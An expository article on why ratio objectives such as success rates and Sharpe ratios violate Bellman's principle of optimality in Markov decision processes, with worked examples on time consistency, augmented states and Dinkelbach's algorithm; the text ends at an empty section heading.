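# Why ratio objectives break Bellman's principle and make optimal plans change over time

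## Ratio criteria and what Bellman's principle requires

A ratio criterion scores a course of action by dividing one quantity by another. A success rate divides successes by attempts, an efficiency measure divides reward by cost, and the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average return by its variability. These scores are easy to compute from a finished record but harder to plan for, because dynamic programming, the usual method for planning a sequence of decisions, relies on the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. The principle requires that the remainder of a best plan also be a best plan from wherever the agent has arrived. Expected sums of rewards meet this requirement, but ratios in general do not. With a ratio, the best next action may therefore depend on the record so far. The agent may also later reject a plan that was optimal at the start, even though it still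 uses the same criterion.

### An agent with a success rate

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). An agent repeatedly observes a state and picks an action, and the next state depends only on that state and action. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of that action.

In one example, an agent receives a stream of tasks. The state is the current task's difficulty, easy or hard, and the agent either attempts the task or skips it. It succeeds at 90 percent of the easy tasks it attempts and 30 percent of the hard ones. Whatever it does, the next task is equally likely to be easy or hard. A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, $N$ is the number of successes in a run, and $D$ is the number of attempts. $D$ must be positive, so the agent has to attempt at least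 one task.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in what that choice can depend on. A stationary deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, regardless of time or history, such as "attempt easy tasks, skip hard ones". A stationary randomized policy also depends only on the state but can choose the action at random, for instance attempting a hard task with probability 1/4. A Markov policy can also depend on time, so the agent might attempt hard tasks during the first ten steps and skip them afterwards. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, as in "attempt a hard task only while the success rate is above 80 percent".

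If lotteries are allowed throughout, each of these classes contains the ones before it (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*). The smallest class, stationary deterministic policies, has only four members when there are two states and two actions, while the number of possible histories grows with every step.

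An agent restricted to a smaller class of policies can sometimes do just as well. In *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs*, Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2026) recall the textbook fact that, with finitely many states and bounded rewards, some stationary deterministic policy maximizes the expected total reward. They also construct an MDP with infinitely many states where the loss from such a restriction is extreme. The agent must visit goal states infinitely often. Policies with one bit of memory can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, but every policy that uses only the current state and time succeeds with probability zero.

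For long-run questions it often suffices to know how frequently a policy does what. The occupancy measure records this: the expected share of time that the policy spends in each state-action pair,

$$x(s,a)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Pr(S_t=s,\,A_t=a).$$

A discounted version replaces the plain average with $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Pr(S_t=s,A_t=a)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later visits count for less.

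The agent that attempts only easy tasks spends half its steps attempting easy tasks and half skipping hard ones. It averages 0.5 attempts and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 successes per step, a success rate of 90 percent. An agent that attempts everything averages 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6 successes per step, but it makes one attempt per step, so its success rate is 60 percent. Maximizing the sum therefore favors a different policy than maximizing the ratio, even here, where the past does not matter yet.

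Successes per step and attempts per step are both weighted sums of the entries of $x$, so the success rate is one linear expression divided by another. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of possible discounted occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid defined by linear constraints. Colaço Carr and colleagues review the long-run case, where the corners of the solid come from stationary deterministic policies, provided that no such policy can split the process into separate regions in which the agent may get stuck.

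### Why the Bellman equation works for sums

Suppose the agent has $T$ steps and wants as many successes as possible, with no penalty for failed attempts. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest expected number of successes it can still collect from step $t$ onward in state $s$. After the last step nothing remains, so $V_T(s)=0$, and before that

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

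This is the Bellman equation, and the agent solves it backwards. At the last step an easy task is worth 0.9 and a hard one 0.3, so a task of unknown kind is worth 0.6 on average. One step earlier an easy task is worth 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and a hard one 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and so on back to the start.

The equation does not include the number of successes so far, because past successes add the same constant to every continuation and cannot change their ranking. An agent with seven successes, choosing between a continuation worth three more and one worth two more, compares 10 with 9. With no past successes, it would compare 3 with 2 and make the same choice. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) uses this step in a proof for processes without chance. The cost already incurred is a constant added to the remaining sum, so leaving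 it out does not change the solution to the remaining problem.

When outcomes are random, Bellman's principle also requires that improving the plan on one branch never makes the whole plan worse. Expected totals meet this requirement because they average the branch totals, weighted by their probabilities. A better continuation on one branch raises that average and leaves the other branches unchanged, so the agent can improve each branch separately. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, state the requirement in general form. Suppose two plans coincide up to some time, and from then on the agent would value the first at least as highly as the second whatever has happened. Then it must also value the first at least as highly at every earlier time.

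Variance is a well-known case that does not behave this way. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, attribute this to its non-linearity, which prevents use of the rule that the average of conditional averages is the overall average. Division is also non-linear. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that, in general, a non-linear function of accumulated rewards does not split into the immediate and future parts that the Bellman equation requires.

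### The principle of optimality and time consistency

It is easy to treat these two ideas as one, since for expected sums they hold together.

As Bellman stated it in 1957, the principle of optimality requires that, whatever state the first decision of an optimal plan leads to, the remaining decisions be optimal for a new problem starting in that state. The past can therefore matter only through its effect on the state.

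A plan is time-consistent if it is still optimal when the agent evaluates it again later by the same criterion. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives a definition of this kind, in which the agent solves the problem again after observing some random outcomes and the original solution remains optimal for the later stages. This definition does not use a Bellman equation or specify how much of the past the agent takes into account when it solves the problem again.

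Cohen and Elliott let the decision-maker choose, at each date, only among plans that agree with what it has already done. They point out that, as a result, an investor who can only buy and hold is trivially time-consistent, because there is no later choice to make. Consistency in this sense does not mean that the investor won't regret the decision.

A plan can fail the principle and still be time-consistent. If the best action depends on the record, the rest of an optimal plan need not be optimal for an agent that starts afresh in the same state, but an agent that keeps track of the record may still have no reason to change the plan. Whether a plan is time-consistent therefore depends heavily on what one counts as the state. Carpentier and colleagues start from an ordinary problem with an expected sum of costs, which is time-consistent, and add a constraint on the probability of some final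 outcome. The constraint makes the plan inconsistent with the original state, but suitably enlarging the state restores consistency. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) likewise adds a summary of past rewards to the state when the objective is the expected value of some non-additive function of those rewards. A state that includes such a summary, for instance the current $N$ and $D$, is called an augmented state.

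### Which ratio?

"Maximize the success rate" does not fully define a problem, because the success rate can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose that in each run, an agent is equally likely to make one attempt and succeed or to make three attempts and fail at all of them. Calculating the success rate within each run and then averaging gives (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Dividing the average number of successes, 1/2, by the average number of attempts, 2, gives 1/4. The first method weights every run equally, while the second weights every attempt equally, so the failed run counts three times as much as the successful one.

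| Criterion | Formula | Value for the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of expectations | $E[N]/E[D]$ | 1/4 |
| Expected ratio | $E[N/D]$ | 1/2 |
| Long-run ratio | $\lim_{T\to\infty} N_T/D_T$ | 1/4, if the agent repeats the gamble forever |
| Success-rate target of 80 percent | $\Pr(N/D\ge 0.8)$ | 1/2 |
| Mean-to-standard-deviation ratio | $\eta/\sqrt{\zeta}$ | about 0.58, if the gamble repeats and each attempt scores 1 or 0 |

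Here $N_T$ and $D_T$ are the totals after $T$ steps, $\eta$ is the mean reward per step and $\zeta$ its variance.

The ratio of expectations and the expected ratio are special cases of two general objectives from multi-objective decision-making, the study of agents that collect several kinds of reward at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Scalarised expected returns apply a utility function $u$ to the average totals, while expected scalarised returns apply $u$ to each run's totals and then average the results. With $u(N,D)=N/D$, these become the first two rows of the table. The choice between them makes no difference when $u$ is linear, but it matters for a ratio, and the right choice depends on who bears the outcome. In the paper's examples, the first form suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about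 its average throughput and power use. The second suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once, because the utility of an average outcome that no single patient experiences is of little use to them.

The gap between the two can be extreme. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example of a policy that has a higher expected total of each reward than the alternative, yet has zero utility in every episode when the utility function is applied to each episode separately.

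The long-run ratio is defined for a single endless run. Von Essen and Jobstmann (2011), in *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives*, use it for systems such as a server, which they score by the ratio of incoming requests to handled ones. They distinguish it from an older criterion of Cyrus Derman's, which divides one expected cost by another. The running ratio may have no limit, so they use its lower limit, the lowest level to which it keeps returning. For example, if an agent fails once, succeeds twice, fails four times, succeeds eight times and continues in blocks that keep doubling, its success rate swings between about one third and two thirds forever. (Von Essen and Jobstmann, who use this sequence, give the swing as between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic doesn't support that.) If the denominator grows by exactly 1 at each step, the long-run ratio reduces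 to the ordinary average reward, as *Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) notes for reward per unit of cost.

A success-rate target sets a required level $\theta$ for the ratio $N/D$. With a deadline, the agent maximizes the probability that the ratio reaches $\theta$ by then; without one, it tries to keep the long-run ratio at or above $\theta$. Under an 80 percent target with a deadline, a run that ends at 79 percent counts the same as one that ends at 10 percent.

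The mean-to-standard-deviation ratio differs from the others in its denominator, which is a measure of spread and not an accumulated total. Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define the variance by how far the reward at each step strays from the long-run mean,

$$\zeta=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t-\eta\big)^2\Big],$$

after subtracting from the rewards whatever the agent could earn without risk. They count two obstacles to dynamic programming here, the fraction and the risk measure inside it. Nägele and colleagues divide at a different point: they compute the mean and standard deviation within each run, take the quotient, and then average over runs. So the question of when to divide comes up for this ratio as well.

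### Evaluating a plan again midway

Suppose the agent stops partway through a run, with $n$ successes in $d$ attempts, and asks whether its plan is still the best. Let $N'$ and $D'$ be the totals still to come. It can go about this in two ways:

- In whole-record evaluation it includes what it has already accumulated. The expected ratio becomes $E[(n+N')/(d+D')]$ and the ratio of expectations becomes $(n+E[N'])/(d+E[D'])$.
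- In forward-only evaluation it drops the past and uses $E[N'/D']$ or $E[N']/E[D']$.

For a sum of rewards, counting the reward $n$ already collected makes no difference, since $n+E[N']$ and $E[N']$ rank continuations identically. The literature on time inconsistency often uses the forward-only evaluation. In *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023), for example, the agent at time 0 maximizes an objective from its initial state, the agent at a later time maximizes the same objective from the state it has reached, and the two may want different policies. Exponential discounting keeps them in agreement when the objective is a sum. With a ratio objective, whether the later agent keeps to the original plan can depend on which of the two evaluations it uses.

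The two earlier runs, which began with 1 of 1 and 0 of 3 tasks completed, now continue. In each, the agent chooses between a single task it is certain to complete and a series of four tasks of which it is certain to complete three.

| Totals counted | Single task | Series of four |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record after 1 of 1 | 2/2 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Whole record after 0 of 3 | 1/4 = 25% | 3/7 ≈ 43% |
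| Future only, after either opening | 1/1 = 100% | 3/4 = 75% |

Before the run begins, an agent that maximizes the expected ratio plans to take the single task after the good opening and the series after the bad one. If the bad opening occurs, the agent keeps to this plan under whole-record evaluation, because the series still scores higher, 43 percent against 25. Under forward-only evaluation it abandons the plan, because the single task scores 100 percent and the series 75. Whether the plan changes therefore depends on the evaluation method, since the agent's situation is the same in both cases.

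Keeping the whole record does not always protect a plan if the agent maximizes the ratio of expectations instead. Its best plan at the start is then to choose the series after either opening, which yields 3.5 expected successes from 6 expected attempts, or 58 percent. The plan that was best for the expected ratio yields 2.5 from 4.5, or 56 percent. But if the good opening occurs, evaluating the whole record gives 100 percent for the single task and 80 percent for the series, so the agent switches to the single task. It switches even though it still counts everything in its own run, because the averages no longer include the run that began with three failures.

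## Why the best continuation need not belong to the best plan

When an agent maximizes its success rate, the best continuation may not belong to the best plan, even if every outcome is certain. Suppose a run begins with two tasks that the agent has to attempt and is certain to fail. With 0 successes in 2 attempts, it then chooses between two options. The short option is a single task that it is certain to complete. The long option is a series of ten tasks, of which it is certain to complete eight. The run ends after either one. Since nothing is random, the ratio of expectations and the expected ratio both equal $N/D$, so it doesn't matter here which of these two objectives the agent maximizes.

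The short option has the higher success rate, 100 percent against 80. But the agent's score covers the whole run, including the two failures, so the short option brings it to 1/3 and the long option to 8/12, or 2/3. The best plan at the start therefore violates Bellman's principle of optimality, because it takes the long option even though an agent starting afresh in the same state would do better with the short one.

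Suppose the agent reconsiders when it reaches the choice. Under forward-only evaluation, it compares 100 percent with 80 percent, abandons the plan and ends the run at 1/3, half of what the plan would have given it. Under whole-record evaluation, it compares 1/3 with 2/3 and keeps the plan. Without chance, whole-record evaluation always keeps the agent on its plan, because the agent compares options midway by the run's final score, the same number it used to choose the plan at the start.

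Cohen and Elliott prove that their requirement that later rankings carry back to earlier times is necessary and sufficient for an agent's optimal plans to be time-consistent whatever policies are available. Forward-only evaluation does not meet this requirement, since the agent ranks the long option first at the start and the short option first at the choice. Cohen and Elliott also note that inconsistency can only appear as a later decision that looks worse from the earlier date. Here, the switch looks like a gain from 80 to 100 percent when evaluated at the choice, and like a loss only when evaluated at the start.

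### When the long option is better

Now let the agent arrive at the choice with any record of $n$ successes in $d$ attempts. The long option is better when

$$\frac{n+8}{d+10}>\frac{n+1}{d+1}.$$

Both denominators are positive, so the agent can multiply them out. Writing $n+8$ as $(n+1)+7$ and $d+10$ as $(d+1)+9$, the product $(n+1)(d+1)$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves $7(d+1)>9(n+1)$, or

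$$\frac{n+1}{d+1}<\frac{7}{9}.$$

The left side is the agent's overall success rate if it takes the short option. Compared with the short option, the long option adds nine attempts and seven successes to the totals. Those nine attempts raise the overall rate only if their own success rate, 7/9 or about 78 percent, is above the overall rate with the short option. Similarly, another test raises a student's average only if the new score is above the current average.

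A poor record therefore favors the long option and a good record the short one, although the state and the options are the same.

| Record before the choice | After the short option | After the long option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 1/3 ≈ 33.3% | 8/12 ≈ 66.7% | Long |
| 2 of 2 | 3/3 = 100% | 10/12 ≈ 83.3% | Short |
| 3 of 4 | 4/5 = 80.0% | 11/14 ≈ 78.6% | Short |
| 6 of 8 | 7/9 ≈ 77.8% | 14/18 ≈ 77.8% | Equal |
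| 9 of 12 | 10/13 ≈ 76.9% | 17/22 ≈ 77.3% | Long |

The last three records all have a success rate of 75 percent but lead to three different answers. One more success raises 3 of 4 above 7/9, but it raises 9 of 12 much less. So the agent needs to remember how many successes and attempts it has had, not just its success rate.

The same derivation works for any two continuations. If they have totals $(n_1,d_1)$ and $(n_2,d_2)$, and the second is longer, the second is better exactly when

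$$\frac{n+n_1}{d+d_1}<\frac{n_2-n_1}{d_2-d_1}.$$

Forward-only evaluation is this rule with $n=d=0$. It compares the short option's 100 percent with 7/9 every time, so it always picks the short option. When the record is very long, the left side is close to the current success rate $n/d$, so the long option must add at least about $n/d$ successes per extra attempt to be worth choosing. The current success rate then acts much like the exchange rate $\lambda$ of the next section.

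### Why sums keep their order and ratios do not

Adding the same past to two continuations preserves the order of their sums, but not always the order of their ratios. For example, 1 success in 1 attempt is a higher success rate than 8 in 10. But if the past had 0 successes in 2 attempts, the totals are 1 in 3 and 8 in 12, so the second continuation gives the higher overall rate.

This happens because the success rate of a whole run is a weighted average of the past rate and the continuation's rate, and the weights depend on the continuation. If the continuation has $n'$ successes in $d'$ attempts,

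$$\frac{n+n'}{d+d'}=\frac{d}{d+d'}\cdot\frac{n}{d}+\frac{d'}{d+d'}\cdot\frac{n'}{d'}.$$

After two failures, the short option makes up only a third of all attempts, so even its perfect success rate brings the overall rate to just 33 percent. The long option makes up five sixths of all attempts, so its 80 percent success rate brings the overall rate to 67 percent. A longer continuation dilutes the past record more, which helps an agent with a poor record and hurts one with a good record.

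The same arithmetic is behind Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better than another in every part of the data but worse overall. Suppose agent A completes 1 of 4 tasks in the morning and 1 of 1 in the afternoon, while agent B completes 1 of 5 and then 8 of 10. A is ahead in the morning, 25 percent to 20, and in the afternoon, 100 percent to 80. Over the whole day, however, A completes 2 of 5 tasks, or 40 percent, and B completes 9 of 15, or 60 percent. A falls behind because it made most of its attempts in the morning, when both agents did badly, while B made most of its attempts in the afternoon.

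The planning example is a borderline case of the paradox. The two plans tie in the first part, because they share it, and the short option has the higher rate in the second. Statisticians facing the paradox have to decide whether to compare the parts or the whole, and this can depend on what caused the difference in weights. For the agent, the criterion determines which to compare. If its score covers the whole run, the agent should compare the combined rates.

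### The monotonicity condition

Dynamic programming builds a best plan out of best partial plans, and its theorists asked early on when this is legitimate. Mitten (1964), in *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes*, showed that it works under certain restrictions on how the returns of the parts combine. Denardo (1966), in *Elements of sequential decision processes*, builds on an assumption of monotonicity: increasing the return from future states cannot decrease the present return. In symbols, let $h(s,a,v)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ when everything afterwards is worth $v$. Monotonicity requires that

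$$v\ge v' \quad\text{implies}\quad h(s,a,v)\ge h(s,a,v').$$

For sums, $h(s,a,v)=r(s,a)+v$, and the condition clearly holds.

The first problem with a ratio, before monotonicity, is that the ratio of the remainder doesn't determine the ratio of the whole. After two failures, a continuation with a success rate of 80 percent brings the overall rate to 8/12, or 67 percent, if it has ten tasks, but to 4/7, or 57 percent, if it has five. No function $h$ of the ratio alone can give both answers. Passing back the two totals $(n',d')$ instead of their ratio solves this problem, since two failures turn them into $(n',d'+2)$. But if the agent ranks these pairs by their ratios, the update is not monotone. It turns (1, 1) and (8, 10) into (1, 3) and (8, 12), which reverses their order.

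Denardo shows that under monotonicity a single policy is optimal for every state. The example has no such policy, because any policy that is best from the start takes the long option, while any policy that is best from the choice onward takes the short one.

Replacing the numbers with a ranking doesn't help, because with a ratio the ranking of continuations can change when the agent takes the past into account. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) uses rankings instead of numbers for dynamic programming in general, and gives conditions on the preferences under which the recursive procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions.

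The condition is easy to overlook. *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* finds that a published procedure of this kind for balancing assembly lines under uncertainty generally violates monotonicity, so its solutions may not be optimal. The procedure does give optimal solutions for one class of problems, but an ordinary dynamic program could replace it there. Carraway, Moskowitz and Morin (1990) argue that dynamic programming has rarely been applied to problems with several criteria because monotonicity is so easily violated.

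There are two general ways around the problem. The first is to discard fewer partial plans. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a doctoral dissertation, finds the conditions that guarantee monotonicity fairly restrictive in practice and proposes a generalized method, in which the rule for discarding partial plans can differ from the overall preference and from state to state. For a success rate, a safe rule is to discard a continuation only if another has at least as many successes and no more attempts. Adding the same past results to both continuations cannot reverse that comparison. This rule discards neither (1, 1) nor (8, 10), so the agent carries both back to the start, adds the two failures to each and only then divides. The drawback is that the list of surviving continuations can become long.

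The second way is to add the record to the state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) studies agents that maximize the expected value of a non-linear function of several reward totals. Its example uses the product of two totals. On its own, a continuation worth (1, 1) beats one worth (10, 0), since their products are 1 and 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second continuation is now much better, and the preference has reversed without any division.

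Peng and colleagues prove that a recursion works again once the value function also depends on the accumulated rewards and the number of steps remaining. For a success rate without discounting, it takes the form

$$V_t(s,n,d)=\max_a E\big[V_{t+1}(s',n',d')\big],\qquad V_T(s,n,d)=\frac{n}{d},$$

where $n'$ and $d'$ are now the record after the next step. The agent divides only once, at the end. Before that it merely takes averages, so the recursion is monotone. At the choice with a record of 0 of 2, it compares 1/3 with 2/3 and selects the long option.

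### When the agent cannot influence the denominator

All the reversals of success rates so far involve continuations of different lengths. If two continuations both contain $m$ attempts, the whole-run rates are $(n+n_1)/(d+m)$ and $(n+n_2)/(d+m)$, so the continuation with more successes gives the higher rate whatever the record.

This carries over to expected ratios with random outcomes. Suppose the final number of attempts $D$ is fixed in advance. Then $E[N/D]=E[N]/D$, each success is worth $1/D$, and the objective is an ordinary sum, which the Bellman equation can handle. If the agent from the previous section, which can attempt or skip easy and hard tasks, were scored on successes per task offered instead of successes per task attempted, its denominator would be fixed and it would attempt every task. However, this is a different goal, since it no longer rewards the agent for being selective.

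The denominator can even be random, as long as the agent's actions don't affect it. With $n$ successes so far and $N'$ still to come, the expected ratio given the history is

$$E\Big[\frac{n+N'}{D}\Big]=n\,E\Big[\frac1D\Big]+E\Big[\frac{N'}{D}\Big].$$

The first term is the same for every continuation because no action changes $D$. Past successes therefore don't affect which continuation is best, just as they don't for sums. The agent may still need to track anything that helps it predict $D$, such as the number of attempts so far, because a success counts for more in a run with fewer attempts.

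Forward-only evaluation can go wrong even in this case, because it divides by the attempts still to come instead of by $D$. Suppose an agent has made 10 attempts, and its run is equally likely to end after 11 or 20 attempts. It can either succeed at the next attempt and never again, or fail at the next attempt and succeed at three of the later ones, if there are any. Counting all attempts, the first option adds (1/11 + 1/20)/2, or about 0.070, to the expected ratio, and the second adds (0 + 3/20)/2 = 0.075. Counting only future attempts, the first scores (1 + 1/10)/2 = 0.55 and the second (0 + 3/10)/2 = 0.15. The ranking reverses even though the agent can't affect the number of attempts. This could not happen if the agent knew the total in advance, because each method would then divide both options by the same fixed number.

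### Computing a ratio recursively and optimizing it recursively

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to optimize means, Sharpe ratios and other non-additive objectives without changing the rewards or enlarging the state. They observe that a few running statistics are enough to compute many such objectives one reward at a time. For the mean, these are the number of rewards and their sum, which both start at zero and are updated with each reward. Dividing the final sum by the final count gives the mean. If every attempt is one step, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this mean is the success rate.

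Like the Bellman equation, the computation runs backwards from the end of a run, and it gives the right answer for a fixed plan. If we write each pair as (successes, attempts), the long option starts as (8, 10). Adding the second failure gives (8, 11), and adding the first gives (8, 12), a success rate of 2/3.

Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state, and prove that its statistics satisfy a Bellman equation with a maximum over actions. Denardo uses monotonicity to prove that such a policy exists, but Tang and colleagues make being best from every state part of their definition. No policy in the example meets that definition, so Tang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

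The equation still has exactly one solution, but it gives the start only half the value of the best plan. At the choice, (1, 1) has a higher ratio than (8, 10), so taking the maximum selects the short option. The two failures then turn (1, 1) into (1, 3), which gives the start a value of 1/3.

The paper gives conditions under which the solution is unique. The main one is contraction, which means that an update brings any two statistics closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Contraction ensures that the equation has only one solution, while monotonicity links that solution to the best plan. Bertsekas, in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, traces the contraction approach to a 1967 paper by Denardo and lists models that rely on monotonicity alone as a separate class. A recent textbook from QuantEcon, a project that publishes teaching material on quantitative economics, drops contraction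 from its high-level theory and builds on the preservation of order instead.

The mean doesn't meet the contraction condition either, at least not with the kinds of distance Tang and colleagues discuss. A new reward shifts both pairs of statistics equally, so the ordinary distance between them stays the same. If distance is instead the difference between the resulting means, it can grow. The means of the short and long options differ by 20 percentage points on their own, but by about 23 after one failure, when they are 1/2 and 8/11.

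The method needs an update that preserves order, meaning that if one set of statistics ranks above another, it must not rank below it after both are updated with the same reward. The discounted sum, maximum and minimum have this property, but the mean and the range do not. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, which an agent might want to keep small. The rewards 9 and 10 have a smaller range than 3 and 5, but including a third reward of 4 in each set makes the ranges 6 and 2. Tang and colleagues mention that an earlier method, which they treat as a special case of theirs, uses order-preserving updates, but they do not make this a condition of their own theorems.

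Their version of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state from experience, updates an action's value by adding the reward just received before it compares the options that follow. After the second failure it therefore compares 1/2 with 8/11 and uses the long option in the update, so the value at the start correctly comes out as 2/3. But the final policy ranks actions by their future statistics alone, so it takes the short option at that choice, and the run ends at 1/3 instead of the 2/3 that the agent learned.

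Including one past reward doesn't always give the right value either. If a success followed the two failures, the update would compare 2/2 with 9/11 and carry the short option back. But with the full record of 1 of 3, the long option is still better, because it would lead to 9/13 instead of 2/4.

The paper's experiments do not settle whether this matters in practice. In one, an agent crosses a grid of three rows and four columns from corner to corner. Every direct route takes five steps, and with this grid's rewards a detour can only lower the mean. The routes that could have the highest mean therefore all have the same denominator, and the agent that maximizes the mean takes the same route as the one that maximizes the discounted sum.

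In a second, more demanding experiment, the agent divides a portfolio among 11 sectors of the American stock market and tries to maximize its Sharpe ratio. On later data not used in training, the recursive method averaged 1.12, against 0.48 for the method of Nägele and colleagues, which adds a summary of past rewards to the state, and 0.29 for an older approximation. The standard deviations across five repetitions were large, between 0.79 and 1.22. The result suggests that a method without a guarantee of optimality can still learn better than one with a more faithful objective. It doesn't show that the recursive method found the plan with the highest Sharpe ratio, because the comparison includes only other learned policies.

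## Turning a ratio into a sum with a fixed exchange rate

An agent that maximizes the ratio of expected successes to expected attempts, $E[N]/E[D]$, can still plan with the Bellman equation if it fixes an exchange rate $\lambda$ and subtracts $\lambda$ successes for every attempt. Its objective is then $E[N]-\lambda E[D]$, which is an ordinary expected sum. If $\lambda$ equals the best achievable ratio, the policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes the ratio. The agent doesn't know the best ratio in advance, but it can find it by solving a short series of expected-sum problems.

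Dinkelbach gave this method its usual form in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967). He based it on a theorem Jagannathan had published a year earlier and related it to a procedure that Isbell and Marlow had used in 1956 for ratios of linear functions.

### Why the right price gives the best ratio

Let $F(\lambda)$ be the highest priced sum that any policy $\pi$ can reach at price $\lambda$:

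$$F(\lambda)=\max_\pi\big(E_\pi[N]-\lambda E_\pi[D]\big).$$

For a single policy, the sum is a straight line in $\lambda$ with slope $-E_\pi[D]$. $F$ equals the highest of these lines at each $\lambda$, so it is convex, and it is decreasing because every line slopes downward. A larger $\lambda$ favors policies with fewer attempts, because their lines fall more slowly.

To see where $F$ crosses zero, write $\rho_\pi$ for the policy's own ratio, $E_\pi[N]/E_\pi[D]$. Then

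$$E_\pi[N]-\lambda E_\pi[D]=E_\pi[D]\,(\rho_\pi-\lambda).$$

Let $\lambda^*$ be the best ratio that any policy attains. When the exchange rate is $\lambda^*$, the bracket is zero for policies with the best ratio and negative for all others, so $F(\lambda^*)=0$ and only policies with the best ratio attain this maximum. $F$ is positive at lower rates, where the bracket is positive for those policies, and negative at higher rates, where the bracket is negative for every policy.

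The agent can therefore use the sign of $F$ to determine whether its guess for $\lambda$ is too low or too high. Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, point out that the sign alone is enough for a binary search, which halves the range of possible values with each test.

### The algorithm

Dinkelbach's algorithm uses more than the sign. It also uses the policy that the agent finds at each price.

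1. Guess $\lambda$, for instance the ratio of some policy that the agent already has.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP in which every step pays its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost, here the number of attempts.
3. If the highest priced sum is zero, stop. The policy has the best ratio, and that ratio is $\lambda$.
4. Otherwise, calculate $E[N]/E[D]$ for the policy just found, make this the new $\lambda$, and return to step 2.

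In the example with two certain failures followed by a choice, the plan with the short option completes 1 of 3 tasks and the plan with the long option completes 8 of 12. Suppose the agent starts from the short plan's ratio, 1/3.

| Price $\lambda$ | Short plan, $1-3\lambda$ | Long plan, $8-12\lambda$ | $F(\lambda)$ | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Set $\lambda$ to 8/12 = 2/3 |
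| 2/3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Stop |

The first guess can also be too high. At $\lambda=1$ the short plan scores −2 and the long plan −4, so the agent picks the short plan, sets $\lambda$ to 1/3 and continues as in the table. The two lines cross at $\lambda=7/9$, which is also the success rate of the nine extra attempts in the long option. The agent picks the long plan at any $\lambda$ below 7/9, so it can act correctly without knowing $\lambda^*$ exactly.

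The algorithm stops because the ratio improves every round and there are only finitely many policies. If the guess $\lambda$ is below $\lambda^*$, the largest sum at that exchange rate is positive, and by the identity above the policy that attains it has a ratio greater than $\lambda$. After the first round, every guess is the ratio of an actual policy, so it can't exceed $\lambda^*$, and no ratio repeats before the end. *A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints* (2026) proves that $r$ rounds are enough if the candidates have $r$ different ratios. Allowing randomized policies makes the set of policies infinite but doesn't affect the argument, because a finite MDP with a fixed exchange rate always has a deterministic optimal policy.

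That limit is very cautious, since even 20 states with two actions each allow about a million stationary deterministic policies, and in practice the algorithm is much faster. At each exchange rate, it finds a policy whose line touches $F$ there and crosses zero at the policy's own ratio, which becomes the next guess. This is Newton's method for finding a root. In *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* (1976), Schaible showed that it converges superlinearly, meaning that the error shrinks by a larger factor each time. He also showed that convergence is often quadratic once the guess is close, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits per round. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) raises the order of convergence from 2 to $1+\sqrt2$, about 2.4. For problems with $n$ yes-or-no decisions and whole-number coefficients no larger than $M$, Matsui and colleagues prove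 that the number of rounds grows at most with the logarithm of $nM$, even though there can be $2^n$ candidates.

The method needs a denominator that is bounded away from zero. For the agent that can attempt or skip easy and hard tasks, a task is worth attempting at exchange rate $\lambda$ if its chance of success is greater than $\lambda$. Starting from $\lambda=0$, the agent attempts everything, which gives a success rate of 0.6. At $\lambda=0.6$ it attempts only easy tasks, which gives 0.9. At $\lambda=0.9$ easy tasks contribute exactly zero, so $F$ is zero and the algorithm stops. But an agent that skips every task also scores zero at this exchange rate, and its success rate is undefined. The agent therefore has to exclude that policy, or it may choose that policy when breaking the tie.

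### The price depends on where the problem starts

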